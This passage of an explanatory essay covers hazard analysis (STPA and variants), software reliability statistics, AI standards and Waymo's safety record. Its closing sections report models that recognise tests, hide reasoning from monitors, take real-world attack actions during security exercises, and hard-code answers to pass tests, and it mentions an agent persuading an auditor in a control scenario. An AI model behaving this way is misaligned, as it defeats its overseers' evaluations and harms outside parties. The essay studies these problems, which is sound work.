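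The analyst then has to check the safeguards too. Hidden rows, for example, are medical records that the company keeps longer than patients may expect (L2).

Doshi and colleagues also want safeguards outside the agent. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a calendar. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room, then reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. No attacker is involved. They propose that a separate program should check every action before it happens, using four kinds of rule. For the pharmacy, these might be:

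- Block: the agent may never delete live orders outright.
- Require: a new backup must come before any change to a table's structure.
- Allow: the agent may read the list of medicines without asking.
- Confirm: a person must approve any change to more than 50 live orders.

They keep confirmation for doubtful or high-stakes actions because people who get too many requests stop reading them, as the reviewer did.

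To test the idea, they described the calendar agent's tools and rules in Alloy, a language for logical models, and had a program search every possible sequence of actions up to a set length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is stronger than a test on examples, but it applies to a model of an agent, not a working product. The rules also depend on correct labels, so they would not stop the email if nobody had labeled the appointment as private.

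Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one narrow task because precise requirements are hard to write for a general one. A coding agent that accepts any request in plain English is closer to a general agent. The pharmacy can partly avoid this difficulty by writing rules about the database, which has a known purpose, rather than about everything a developer might ask for.

Their version of STPA derives requirements from stakeholders and losses without a control structure, much like the shortened version in the Carnegie Mellon lecture. For the pharmacy, omitting the control structure would have left out the table showing that the reviewer depended on the agent.

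### From first impressions to full analyses

In the 2022 interviews with 30 practitioners, Rismani and colleagues spent about five minutes explaining each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and about ten minutes discussing it. The practitioners liked that STPA starts with people and what they could lose. They noticed that FMEA offered no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system. They also thought either method would be hard to apply to the inside of a model, and wondered what to do about a model with no fixed use. Some wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would consider it.

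Several of the same researchers then tried both methods on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond the ML Model*). They gathered information from 15 artists and eight people who developed or evaluated such models. They then applied each method to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters for unwanted content, and using a text-to-image product to plan a film. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses.

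Across the three stages, FMEA identified a total of 47 failure modes and STPA identified 47 unsafe control actions. Some findings overlapped. For example, both methods showed that a filter meant to remove languages other than English might also remove new English words, including those of particular social groups, making the product less useful to artists from those groups. But STPA also identified problems between teams. For example, the ethics staff might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use, or the product team might never see the results from the filter that checks finished images.

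The equal totals mean little, since the researchers did not try to make their lists complete. The same person led both kinds of analysis, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. The researchers checked their findings against published work, which can confirm known problems but not new ones. They acknowledge that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that have not happened.

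STPA needed some changes when the researchers applied it to more varied systems. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, analysed a simple statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and the text-to-image case again. They turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE.

The steps stay the same, but PHASE tells analysts to consider social harms, such as loss of privacy, alongside injuries. It draws the system's boundary around the work of developing or using a model, because developers can choose the data but cannot directly choose what the model learns. It also allows for roles that change, since the sepsis alarm advises doctors if they are free to ignore it but in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it. Finally, PHASE adds loss scenarios in which retraining,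 an update or a new use changes what a system does while its safeguards stay the same.

In the sepsis case, too, a doctor who trusts the alarm too much or misreads it could make the wrong diagnosis even if the alarm had passed a test of accuracy or fairness. A test of the model would miss this hazard.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon piloted PHASE with students in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems and revised it after the students gave feedback, so a lecturer can adopt a guideline that students have already used. But that feedback is not evidence that students find more hazards with PHASE. None of the three cases involved an agent, though the researchers expect PHASE to help show where people lack control over one.

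### How far into the model should the analysis go?

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers that applied STPA to systems such as self-driving cars, ships and robots. Fourteen used STPA unchanged. The other 17 mostly combined it with another method, such as fault trees, or extended it to security or privacy. Only two of the 31 covered the development process as well as the system in operation.

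Qi and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because the cause of a learned system's mistake may lie in its data or training. Another gap, in their view, is that the analysis treats the model as a single box. Their version, DeepSTPA, adds the stages of development and the layers inside the neural network to the control structure. They tried it on an automatic braking system trained with reinforcement learning. One unsafe control action they identified was a developer leaving a secondary goal out of the reward. Finding this before training is useful because such omissions can lead to reward hacking.

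The case for adding development to the analysis is strong, but doing so doesn't require a new method. The text-to-image study had already applied ordinary STPA to the preparation of training data. The case for adding layers is weaker. In one example, a layer extracts too little information from an image because of a badly chosen setting. A developer chose that setting, so the problem could just as well go under development. An analyst would also have to understand the network much better than most developers do to say which layer caused a particular mistake.

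Qi and colleagues concluded that DeepSTPA was more effective than STPA, but they rated both analyses themselves and did not count the hazards each one found. They used another team's STPA of a braking system as the baseline, and rated its coverage of hazards "partially" and their own "comprehensively". A diagram with more boxes will almost always lead analysts to identify more unsafe control actions. Qi and colleagues also rated DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult.

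### Adding to an existing safety argument

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) starts from a published sketch of a safety case. In the sketch, an AI company's staff use a capable agent for research without being sure they can trust it. Other programs and a human auditor check the agent's work to prevent it from leaking the company's secrets. Researchers call such safeguards "AI control", a narrower use of "control" than in STPA, where the term also covers a manager's instructions.

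Mylius took one hazard from a list of 18 and traced four unsafe control actions to loss scenarios. In one, the staff responsible for safeguards detect a leak but delay the shutdown because an important project is unfinished, and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is harmless. In a third, a program resets the agent's memory but nothing confirms that the reset worked. A safety case covering these points would need evidence about the agent, about who can order a shutdown, and about whether auditors can resist persuasion.

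These additions are valuable, but it was easy to improve on the sketch because it was never meant to be complete. Mylius says so, and accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The company was also hypothetical, so nobody could check whether its staff lacked the authority to shut the agent down.

### Using a language model to find the hazards

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, wanted to make STPA practical for everyday software. They analysed an app that recommends walking trails through ChatGPT, and used GPT-4o to suggest ideas at each step. They identified 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. From these they derived 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 with GPT-4o's help. GPT-4o went through all the losses in a few minutes, for less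 than two dollars.

Some of the hazards are useful to know, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have anticipated without a systematic analysis. Others are weaker. The loss "lack of personalization" comes from the hazard that the system does not support customisation, which is nearly the same thing. Another hazard, the lack of a central dashboard, is a missing safeguard rather than a dangerous state. The analysis also lists fifty hazards, at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend.

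The model suggested 10 to 15 safeguards per hazard. The researchers followed up three hazards (poor personalisation, lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent) but not the dangerous trails, the hazard most likely to kill someone. The work on monitoring was useful, though. When they checked their planned dashboard for unsafe control actions, they realised that nothing ensured anyone would look at it, so they added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a monthly meeting with the person responsible.

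This is an illustration in a position paper, and Hong and colleagues did not test whether the hazards were the right ones. They had no list of actual incidents and no second team working without the language model to compare against. They admit that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. The model makes the list easy to write, but somebody still has to read it, and at a minute per hazard, 1,159 hazards would take more than 19 hours.

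In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) warn that such tools can also cite safety standards that do not exist, write constraints too vague to test, and leave no record of how they reached a result. Their own tool creates a blank entry for each command and each of the four types of unsafe control action. The language model must fill in every entry or explain why it does not apply, which prevents the model from skipping a type but not from leaving a controller out of the diagram. With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

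They then analysed the tool itself with STPA. One hazard they found was that a report could be emailed with errors still in it, so the tool now blocks the finished report until the errors are gone or an engineer records a reason for overriding the block. They also gave the language model 21 written principles, such as not inventing facts. On 20 prompts designed to cause trouble, these principles raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, whereas a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not help. The score measures how responsibly the tool writes, so an analysis that scores well can still miss an important hazard.

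Hong and colleagues worry that developers without safety training will produce superficial analyses if a model does most of the work. Students face the same risk, and if they read the model's list before making their own, nobody will know what they could have found without it.

### Are the objections convincing?

One manager in the 2022 interviews said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at", and others worried about time and expertise. The time needed depends on the scope. The students in Stuttgart had two hours per analysis, and the text-to-image study took 10 to 12 hours for each method at each stage. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would have been a small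 effort for the result, but the claim depends on hindsight, and one of its two authors was Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook. Mylius recommends that a company start with its worst loss and leave the others for later.

The need for experts is a more serious objection. Mylius thinks that someone already working in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks, but few software companies employ such a person. The Stuttgart students managed without one, but they analyzed machines whose purpose was clear. For a learned system, an analyst also needs to know how training can go wrong, which a safety engineer may not know. The engineer could work with someone who does, but that costs more.

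Unclear boundaries are sometimes a reason to do the analysis. A researcher in the interviews said that getting people to write down a model of the entire system was very difficult. If the pharmacy's staff cannot say who can change the gate's rules, they have found a problem before reaching the third step. But the objection is sound for a company that sells a general model to thousands of other companies. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon narrow the boundary to one use, such as planning a film, and the seller cannot do that for every customer. The seller can still analyse its own decisions, including how it trains, tests and releases the model.

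Long lists are largely avoidable. PHASE recommends starting with four to six losses, never more than ten, and two to six hazards. Since every unsafe control action is linked to a loss, the pharmacy can address those that threaten a patient before those that only cost money. A short list may leave out something important, but a long one may too.

The practitioners' request for concrete evidence is still the hardest to answer. None of these studies, including the two from 2026, compared a group using STPA to analyse a learned system with a group that spent the same time on it without a method. Much of the work also comes from a few people who already favour hazard analysis. Kästner, for example, co-wrote the trail and calendar papers as well as the Carnegie Mellon lecture. The pharmacy would make a reasonable test. Researchers could build a copy with ten hidden faults, such as the setting that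 sends "test" commands to the live database, and give two groups of developers an afternoon to find them, one using STPA and the other no method. They should also count false alarms, because a team that lists a thousand hazards will probably include all ten faults.

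## Which assumptions of safety engineering fail for learned systems?

The pharmacy's analysts did not need to know how often the model made mistakes or describe everything it should do. Other parts of safety engineering assume that engineers can specify how a component should behave, find out how often it fails, back it up with something that fails independently, limit the conditions it is used in, and test the same system that people will use. Learned systems weaken all five assumptions, though some much more than others.

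### Behaviour can be specified

Engineers test a component against a requirement. If a valve must close within two seconds, they can time it to see whether it fails. Qi and colleagues accept that analysts can usually treat an ordinary component as a single unit, because people understand its specification and how it works.

No written specification exists for recognising a pedestrian, so the labelled training pictures have to serve as one, including their gaps. If none of the pictures shows a person carrying a mattress, the developers have never stated what the car should do when it encounters such a person.

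Requirements for general assistants are even harder to write. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect badly specified or misinterpreted instructions to cause more accidents as assistants become more autonomous. Everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash, but people may disagree about what counts as a failure of an AI assistant. Rismani and colleagues point out that many harms from AI are contested and depend on the context.

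However, engineers can often specify the product even when they cannot specify the model. Suppose a car travels at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres a second), takes half a second to react, and slows by 7 metres a second every second:

Stopping distance = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 7 + 14 = 21 metres

The model therefore has to detect pedestrians at least 21 metres ahead, whatever they look like. The team can then decide how often the model must succeed, and test its success rate separately at night, in rain and for wheelchair users. The team can set this requirement because the car has one purpose and obeys known physics. An assistant that gives advice on any subject has no equivalent of the 21-metre requirement, although a company can still forbid particular actions, as the pharmacy does with its gate.

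### Failure rates can be known

Engineers can count how often pumps fail, but a program that fails on a certain input may fail on it every time. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that a failure rate still makes sense for software because inputs arrive from the outside world more or less at random, so the errors do too.

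If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, and the inputs are independent, then:

P(no failures in n tests) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a system passes all n tests. To find out how bad it could still be, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound is therefore 0.3 per cent, or about one failure in 333. The true failure rate may be much lower, but the tests cannot show that. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

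For a system that runs continuously, hours take the place of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the usual requirement for airliners as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need:

3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours without a failure

That is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with ten thousand copies running day and night. The requirement itself is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a system that only just meets it has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

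Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, should give it only even odds of running another 1,000 without one. To give it even odds of running a billion hours without a failure, that person would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

Unlike aircraft software, most learned models make mistakes often enough for developers to count them. If a camera misses one pedestrian in 100, a few thousand labelled pictures will give a good estimate. Very low error rates are harder to establish, because someone has to know the right answer to every test. To show that the camera errs on fewer than one picture in a million, developers would need 3 million pictures without an error. If the people labelling them got one in 1,000 wrong, the set would contain 3,000 bad labels, far more than the number of camera errors being sought. *Validation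 of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at the authors' earlier work, described a similar change in ordinary software. Faster computers had made enormous simulated tests possible, so doubts now centred on whether the simulation and the program that marked the results were right.

Developers can reply that many jobs do not need a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could make patients safer. The same argument applies to driving.

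### Backups fail independently

Suppose two learned models examine each picture, and the car fails to brake only if both miss the pedestrian. Each model misses 5 per cent of pedestrians. A student who draws this as an AND gate and multiplies gets a failure rate of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent.

As with the infusion pump's alarm, that assumes independence. If the errors have a correlation of ρ (0 for none, 1 if the models always err together), the formula is:

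P(both err) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5:

P(both err) = 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.026

The car now misses 2.6 per cent of pedestrians, more than ten times as many as the student expected. Almost all of that rate comes from the second term, which is zero when the errors are independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that such a correlation can arise even when two teams have worked separately, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one picture in ten is dark and blurred, and each model misses the pedestrian in half of those pictures but makes no errors on the rest. Each model then errs on 5 per cent of all pictures. If their errors on the dark pictures are unrelated, both err on a quarter of those pictures, or 2.5 per cent of the total. The correlation between the two models' errors is then about 0.47.

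In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of an ordinary program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Two learned models may also fail together because they share training pictures, labelling mistakes or an underlying model.

A second model may still be worth having. In the example, it cuts misses from 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using different versions of ordinary software can also be expected to give some gain over using a single version.

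Developers can also measure the correlation when errors are common. In 10,000 labelled pictures, two models would both err on about 25 if their errors were independent, and on about 262 if the correlation were 0.5. This check does not work for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for a century and probably never see them fail together. If the testers assumed independence, they would underestimate the joint failure rate about a thousandfold.

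The most effective remedy is a backup that fails for different reasons, such as radar alongside a camera, or the resistance sensor on the train's doors.

### Operating conditions are bounded

Engineers can test a pressure tank at twice its rated pressure and reasonably conclude that it will be safe at the rated one, because the strain on the metal rises fairly smoothly. With software, passing a difficult test does not guarantee passing an easier one because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, a program can fail on a particular combination of events without any identifiable stress having been too high.

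The main problem for learned systems is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers use to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. The inputs can be new, as when a vision system trained in a dry climate is used in snow. The right answer for the same input can change, for example if a city gives a flashing light a new meaning. The proportions of different kinds of images can also change, even when each image is familiar.

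A changed mix alone can make a test result misleading. Suppose a camera misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in dry weather and 20 per cent in snow:

Test set with 1 per cent snow: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 1.2%

City with 30 per cent snow: 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%

The car fails to detect more than five times as many people, although nobody has changed the model. The city could have predicted this increase if the developers had reported results for the two conditions separately, but it would have had no data to do so if the test set had contained no snow.

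The system may also give no warning that an input is unlike its training data. A typical detector scores every picture, including unfamiliar ones, and the score can be high and wrong. The 3/n rule does not help, because it applies only when the tests are drawn from the same range of conditions as actual use.

Companies can respond by restricting where and when a system operates. They can also add a separate program that stops the system or calls a person when it detects an unfamiliar input. Some limits, such as a map of permitted streets, are easy to enforce, but it is impossible to enforce a limit like "no unusual events", and the separate program can miss unfamiliar inputs too.

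### The tested system is the one in use

Aviation regulators approve a specific design, and a manufacturer that changes a part must show that the changed aircraft is still safe. This is manageable because replacing a brake pump does not change the wings. But retraining a neural network can change weights throughout it, so an update meant to improve detection in snow may also affect detection in rain.

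Average accuracy can rise even when an update makes a system more dangerous for some people. Suppose an update to a car's vision model corrects its errors on three pictures in every 100 and introduces errors on two others, raising accuracy from 95 to 96 per cent. If most of the new errors are on pictures of people in wheelchairs, the car has become more dangerous for them.

Learned systems also change often. Qi and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers train each new version on data collected from the one in use. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may have even less control, because the supplier can change the model. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, reached users as an update to a model they already relied on.

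Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm a bad fix can do has no limit. To be as confident after a fix as before it, engineers need to know that it introduced no new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to establish this except another long run without failures. On a strict reading, n in the 3/n rule resets to zero with every update.

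Developers can avoid starting from scratch by comparing the old and new versions on the same inputs. If the two disagree on 500 of 100,000 recorded street scenes, people need to check only those 500. This takes little work and can reveal new errors, but it will not find any that both versions share. Developers can also release the update to a few cars first and keep the old version ready.

### Did ordinary software break the assumptions first?

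Engineers knew about several of these problems long before neural networks were used in cars. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method could validate ultra-high dependability in systems relying on complex software. Butler and Finelli disliked both options they saw, which were to accept a lower requirement or to give up measuring.

Industry went ahead anyway. The British regulator certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on computers to fly, although an official quoted in *Design for Validation* admitted that the regulator could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held. Some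 requirements had become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

When aviation engineers could not measure a failure rate, they traced each requirement to the code that implemented it, reviewed the code, and checked that their tests exercised all of it. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that these practices could justify a figure such as 10⁻⁹, but the practices still provide substantial evidence. They depend on a specification and code that people can read. A learned model has neither, which is a new problem. The loss of the first assumption is therefore the most serious of the five, because it removes what engineers used when the second one failed.

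### How newer standards respond

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cars that become dangerous while working as designed, for example because the specification was incomplete or the camera was not good enough. It also covers foreseeable misuse. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They redesign the car to deal with the known hazards and search for unknown ones through testing and analysis, but nobody can measure directly how many hazardous scenarios are still unknown.

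ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for the AI components of road vehicles, including their data, training and monitoring in use. AMLAS, a free method that the University of York published in 2021, gives similar but more general guidance. It has six stages, each of which produces part of a safety case: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For the braking camera, the 21-metre requirement would belong in the second stage. In the third, the developers would have to justify their choice of pictures, and would have a good chance of noticing that few of them showed wheelchairs.

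UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for a whole autonomous product, such as a car with no human driver. Developers have to argue that their evidence is sufficient, keep the argument up to date as the product changes, and monitor whether its assumptions hold in use. The standard does not prescribe a design or a number of test miles.

Part of a safety case for the braking camera might look like this:

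```
Claim: the car brakes in time for pedestrians on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h
  |-- The model detects pedestrians at least 21 metres ahead
  |     Evidence: test results by lighting, clothing and type of pedestrian
  |-- The brakes stop the car within 14 metres
  |     Evidence: track tests with worn tyres
  |-- The system works only in the stated conditions
  |     Evidence: tests of the street map and the rain sensor
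  |-- Updates do not make any of this untrue
        Evidence: repeated tests and a comparison with the old version
```

Students can challenge each line of a written argument, for example by asking what happens when the rain sensor is dirty or whether anyone included a child in a costume. Weak points are easier to find in such an argument than in a single accuracy figure.

But a safety case depends on sound reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that, if they were rewriting their paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident anyone could be in such claims. Even a small doubt can matter more than the claimed figure. Suppose a safety case puts the failure rate at 10⁻⁹ an hour, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed and the true rate is 10⁻⁵. The weighted average is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the claimed rate.

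Researchers have also proposed safety cases for the most capable general models. Mylius doubts that these can provide high assurance without a systematic search for hazards. In 2025, he examined the safety frameworks of several leading developers and found references to workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but not to a systematic method for finding hazards. He also cites Greenblatt's prediction that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, partly because it is hard to rule out that a model is scheming against its developers.

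### What does Waymo's record prove?

Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the longest public safety records of any learned system. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its figures work out to about 183 such crashes instead of 1,024, and about three crashes causing serious injury or death instead of 58.

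Human drivers do not report every crash, so Waymo assumed that police records omit 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes and raised the human figure accordingly. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The human figure also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it cannot be used to compare the cars with a careful driver.

Waymo chose the method and published the results itself, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The rate was 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute's president said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

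Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities without appreciable snow. Analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The cars have not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. Waymo also combines the miles driven by successive versions of its software, so the record doesn't measure the safety of the current version alone. Waymo acknowledges this and says it uses a separate safety case to decide whether each release is safe enough.

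The comparison did not cover freeways, where Waymo had problems in 2026. In May, it paused freeway driving in several cities to improve how its cars dealt with construction zones. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department said the closure incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving elsewhere as well. It had allowed freeway driving in five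 of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

These incidents were hazards that did not lead to a loss, since nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. A company that monitored only crashes would have learned nothing from them, whereas a safety case claiming "our cars do not enter closed lanes" would have needed revising that night. Three cars in one closure also deserve more attention than three mistakes by unrelated drivers. If the cars were running the same software, they were likely to make the same mistake, which violates the third assumption.

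The incidents show that even a long record provides little evidence about conditions that are rare in it or absent from it. They do not cast doubt on the 82 per cent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Waymo's cars had met one unusual closure per million miles, or 271 closures in their 271 million miles. Even if they had handled every one correctly, the 3/n rule would allow an error rate of up to 1.1 per cent per closure. A fleet that met ten closures a day could then make a mistake about every nine days.

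Waymo can reasonably answer that its record also says something about the company. The cars use much of the same technology on every road, and a development process that has worked in five cities may well work in a sixth. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for this argument. If a process has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is:

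(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For five cities, that gives 6/7, or about 86 per cent. This is encouraging, but not enough on its own to justify carrying passengers. It also assumes that the next place resembles the earlier ones, which is more plausible for another sunny city than for a freeway at night with half its lanes closed. A company moving into new conditions therefore needs new evidence. California's regulator took the same view when it asked Waymo to show that its cars could detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before returning to the freeways.

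### Could a general-purpose model ever have such a record?

It is harder to measure how often a chatbot causes harm than how often a Waymo car crashes, even though popular chatbots have far more users than Waymo has passengers. Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, and a crash is easy to recognise. US companies must report crashes involving driverless cars, and police records provide a rate for human drivers to compare them with. A chatbot developer can count conversations, but a conversation about a drug overdose carries more risk than one about a film. If someone takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice and becomes ill a week later, the developer will probably never find out. There is also no general human error rate for advice to compare a chatbot's with.

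The model's operating conditions are also unbounded. Users bring new tasks and connect the model to new tools, and the developer may replace the model within months. A good record in tutoring is weak evidence of how the model will handle a company's database.

A company could build a useful record for a model doing one job. Suppose a pharmacy used a model to check prescriptions, kept the version fixed and had a pharmacist review every result. After 3,000 prescriptions without a serious error, the pharmacy could be 95 per cent confident that the serious error rate was below one in 1,000, provided that the prescriptions were typical and the pharmacist caught every mistake. To show a rate below one in 100,000, it would need 300,000 prescriptions without a serious error. A large chain could do this, and the record would apply to that version doing that job in those pharmacies.

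Developers cannot wait for a record of the model in use when assessing the risk of the worst harms, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, because the first failure could kill a great many people. They have to rely on tests before release and on safeguards outside the model. Those tests are informative only if the model behaves as it would in use, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

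## What changes when a system behaves differently under test?

Engineers can usually rely on a laboratory test to predict how a brake pump will behave on the road if the pressures and temperatures match, because the pump works the same way whether or not an inspector is present. With a language model, this prediction can fail in two ways.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be under test. If this changes how the model behaves, testers measure behaviour that users will not see. A model that reward hacks, meaning that it scores well without doing the intended task, may behave the same way in testing and in use, but its score is still misleading.

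Evaluation awareness can distort a result badly. Suppose an agent leaks private data in 2 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real, never leaks when it recognises a test, and recognises nine tests in ten:

Leak rate in testing = 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%

If the agent recognizes real tasks as real, it will leak ten times as often in use as it does under test. Running more tests helps when the sample is too small, but here even a million tests would only give a more precise estimate of the leak rate under test, not the rate in use.

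### How often models suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release and describes its recent results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), states that in 96 per cent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

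Testers can hardly assume, then, that this model believes their scenarios are real. But the figure covers one test of one version, and the model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary work. If the model had the same suspicion in 90 per cent of real tasks, the suspicion would barely distinguish tests from use, and the test results might still be a fair guide to how it behaves in use. A rate of 5 per cent would give testers serious reason to doubt those results.

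凤凰网 also mentions an OpenAI experiment that comes closer to showing a change in behaviour. When OpenAI told its agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affects what its models choose to do. Investigators examined a model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a judge scored how far any such awareness had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on a choice. The objection is fair, because a model that notices a test but acts as it would have anyway, a property cheema calls "evaluation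 invariance", poses no problem for the testers.

The direction of the change matters because a system that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In a security exercise at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

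In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. These findings are reason to doubt that the model was just playing a game and would have behaved better in real work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

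A system can also be wrong about being in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security evaluations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the network. In STPA's terms, the controller's process model was wrong, as it was for the nurse who read a daily rate as an hourly one. An analyst who drew the control structure of the test itself might have asked who checks that the network is closed.

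According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in such exercises because of better training or because of greater awareness of the evaluation. Test scores would show the same improvement in either case, but only better training would reassure a user.

### How a good score can be wrong

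When developers train a model by rewarding high scores, the training algorithm has access only to the score, not to what they intended. If a shortcut scores as well as doing the task as intended and is easier to find, training will strengthen the shortcut.

Suppose the pharmacy asks its coding agent to write a function that calculates how many tablets a patient needs each month, and supplies tests based on three sample prescriptions. The agent could write code that recognises those three prescriptions and returns the expected answers. The code would pass every test but be useless for any other prescription. This is usually called cheating, though the word need not imply that the agent intended to deceive.

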